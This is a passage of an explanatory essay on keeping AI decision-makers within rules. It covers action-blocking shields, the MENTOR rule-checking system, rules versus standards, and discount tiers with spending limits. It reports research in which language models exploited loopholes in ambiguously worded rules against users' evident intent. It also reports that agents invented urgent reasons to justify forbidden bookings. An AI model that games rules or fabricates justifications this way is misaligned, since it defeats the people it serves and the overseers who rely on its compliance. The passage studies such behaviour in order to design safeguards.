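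The proof uses a very small example in which a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a shortcut that always ends in an accident. The designer accepts a 50 per cent risk of an accident. A robot that would take the shortcut only in the left room is within that limit, but one that would take it in either room isn't. When a robot in the left room chooses the shortcut, the shield can't tell which kind it is. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with the safe kind, and if it doesn't, it fails to stop the unsafe kind.

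### Rules written in words

Many rules for language models are written as sentences that can be read in more than one way. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a supply of objects, such as gold rings, and told them to keep as many as possible but hand them over on request. A user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one even when it had 10,000. When asked separately what the user wanted, both models always answered "more than one", so they had not misunderstood the request.

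In a second experiment, the models played a card game with a rule of the form "A and B or C". For some cards, one way of grouping the conditions gives a high score and the other a low one. Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a copy that had the two scores swapped. A model that always grouped the conditions the same way would therefore average 50 on their scale, while one that always chose the higher-scoring grouping would average 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3. A similar test with tax rules is harder to interpret because, according to several models, the government would prefer people to pay less.

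Newer models have replaced all of these, and the researchers deliberately gave each model a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the rates are a poor guide to current models in ordinary use. But an AI that optimizes a proxy does have such a conflicting goal. Coarsening its options can close a loophole in a written rule. If the discount company required "some discount" for loyal customers, an AI that can set hundredths of a per cent could offer 0.01 per cent, which is one cent off $100. With tiers of 0, 10 and 20 per cent, the smallest discount that satisfies the rule is 10 per cent.

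Another remedy is to translate the rules into a form software can check. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies' procedural manuals. In its example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance first, must not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

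Before the agent starts work, one language model translates the manual into logical formulas, another writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements between them. Software then calculates which actions would make it impossible to comply and which would bring the task closer to completion. While the agent works, a separate language model turns the user's request and any free-text results into fixed labels. This model identifies the traveller's reason for the trip from the request, so the agent can't supply its own. Ordinary software checks each action against the formulas. If it blocks an action, it gives the agent the rule at stake and suggests a permitted next step.

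The table gives the percentage of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts. The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points.

| Kind of task | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
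| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Some weaker models gained much more. On 51 banking tasks, Llama 3.1 went from 0 to 76 per cent.

MENTOR's suggestions seem to matter as well as its blocking. Anand and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, an existing system that enforces rules without guiding the agent, using rules from their own translation process. The model Gemma 4 succeeded on 16 per cent of the retail tasks with no shield, 19 per cent with AgentSpec and 40 per cent with MENTOR. Agents without guidance often repeated a blocked action. AgentSpec also reads results by matching keywords, which may explain part of the difference.

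The translation can be wrong, especially where the manual is vague, and compliance dropped when Anand and colleagues used weaker models to translate. MENTOR also checks only the agent's actions, not what it writes to people. Even a perfect translation can enforce only what the manual covers, whereas a menu of predefined tool calls excludes everything its developers didn't foresee.

### Rules, standards and unforeseen cases

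Lawyers have long faced the same choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

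This favours rules for an AI that makes many similar decisions. Suppose the discount company spends $5,000 to write and test a rule, which software then applies at almost no cost, while a manager's review of one decision against a standard costs $2. The rule is cheaper after 2,500 decisions, and the AI may make that many in a morning.

A rule can forbid harmless actions and permit harmful ones. A ban on discounts above 25 per cent blocks a 30 per cent offer that might have kept someone subscribing for 20 years, yet still lets the AI charge loyal customers full price. A standard such as "treat loyal customers fairly" covers unfairness that nobody predicted, if someone reviews the AI's decisions and recognizes it.

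In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how finely the law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. In these terms, a set of discount tiers is a rule that draws very few distinctions. Like other rules, it is easy to check, because software only has to confirm that a discount is on the list.

Tiers cover unforeseen cases better than a ban on named actions, but only when the danger depends on an exact value that the tiers happen not to include. They don't help if a permitted tier is harmful or goes to the wrong people.

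### Tiers with a spending limit

To set a spending limit, the company has to foresee that the AI might give away too much, but not how. The table compares such a limit with a ban and with tiers, using the renewal figures from the original example and estimating between them where necessary. The AI offers everyone the same discount, and the limit caps the total it can give away at $1,500, counting only real renewals.

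| Safeguard | Discount for everyone | Renewals counted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.35% | 156 | About $600 |
| Ban on every discount with the billing error | 50% | 92 | −$2,300 |
| Tiers of 0, 10, 20 and 30% | 30% | 86 | −$430 |
| Spending limit | 17.35% | 156 | About $600 |
| Ban and spending limit | About 19% | 79 | About $475 |
| Tiers and spending limit | 10% | 70 | $1,050 |

The company has to find every faulty discount before it can write the ban, and the ban alone then makes matters worse because the AI switches to the 50 per cent discount. As before, the tiers block the billing error even if the company hasn't found it, but they still allow a loss-making discount, which the spending limit rules out. The spending limit alone still allows the 17.35 per cent discount, because that costs only about $1,350 for 78 renewals.

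Together, the tiers and the limit remove both flaws, but the good result in the last row is partly luck. A 20 per cent discount would cost $1,600, just over the limit, so the AI has to drop to 10 per cent. With a limit of $1,600, it would choose 20 per cent, and the company would earn $400. The company therefore still needs a reasonable idea of how much to spend.

Research on online coupons already combines coarse choices with budgets. *FunnelCausalNet* (2026) assigns each customer to one of eight discount tiers under a spending limit. On partly simulated data with a very tight budget, its method earned an estimated 3.92 in extra sales for each unit spent, compared with 3.07 for random assignment.

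Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, studied coupons at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Each week, their AI either gives a rider a coupon or doesn't. It sorts riders into eight groups by how recently they rode, how often, and how much they spent. In its general form, the method can also forbid particular actions for particular groups, limit how often riders get an offer, and guarantee each group a minimum share. They trained the AI on 52 weeks of data and evaluated it on the next 16, with coupons limited to their historical rate. They estimate that it would raise riders' long-term value to Lyft by 19 per cent over past practice, and by 8 per cent over a policy that seeks only immediate gains. These estimates come from past records, not a live trial. The study didn't test finer discounts, so it doesn't show how much value was lost by limiting the AI to two options.

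The AI gained partly by moving coupons from Lyft's most frequent riders to new riders and to valuable ones who had lapsed. The discount company might regard this as unfair to loyal customers, and limiting the AI to two options did not prevent it. A guaranteed minimum for frequent riders would limit the shift. The method would also calculate the guarantee's shadow price, which is the long-term value Lyft would lose by raising the minimum slightly.
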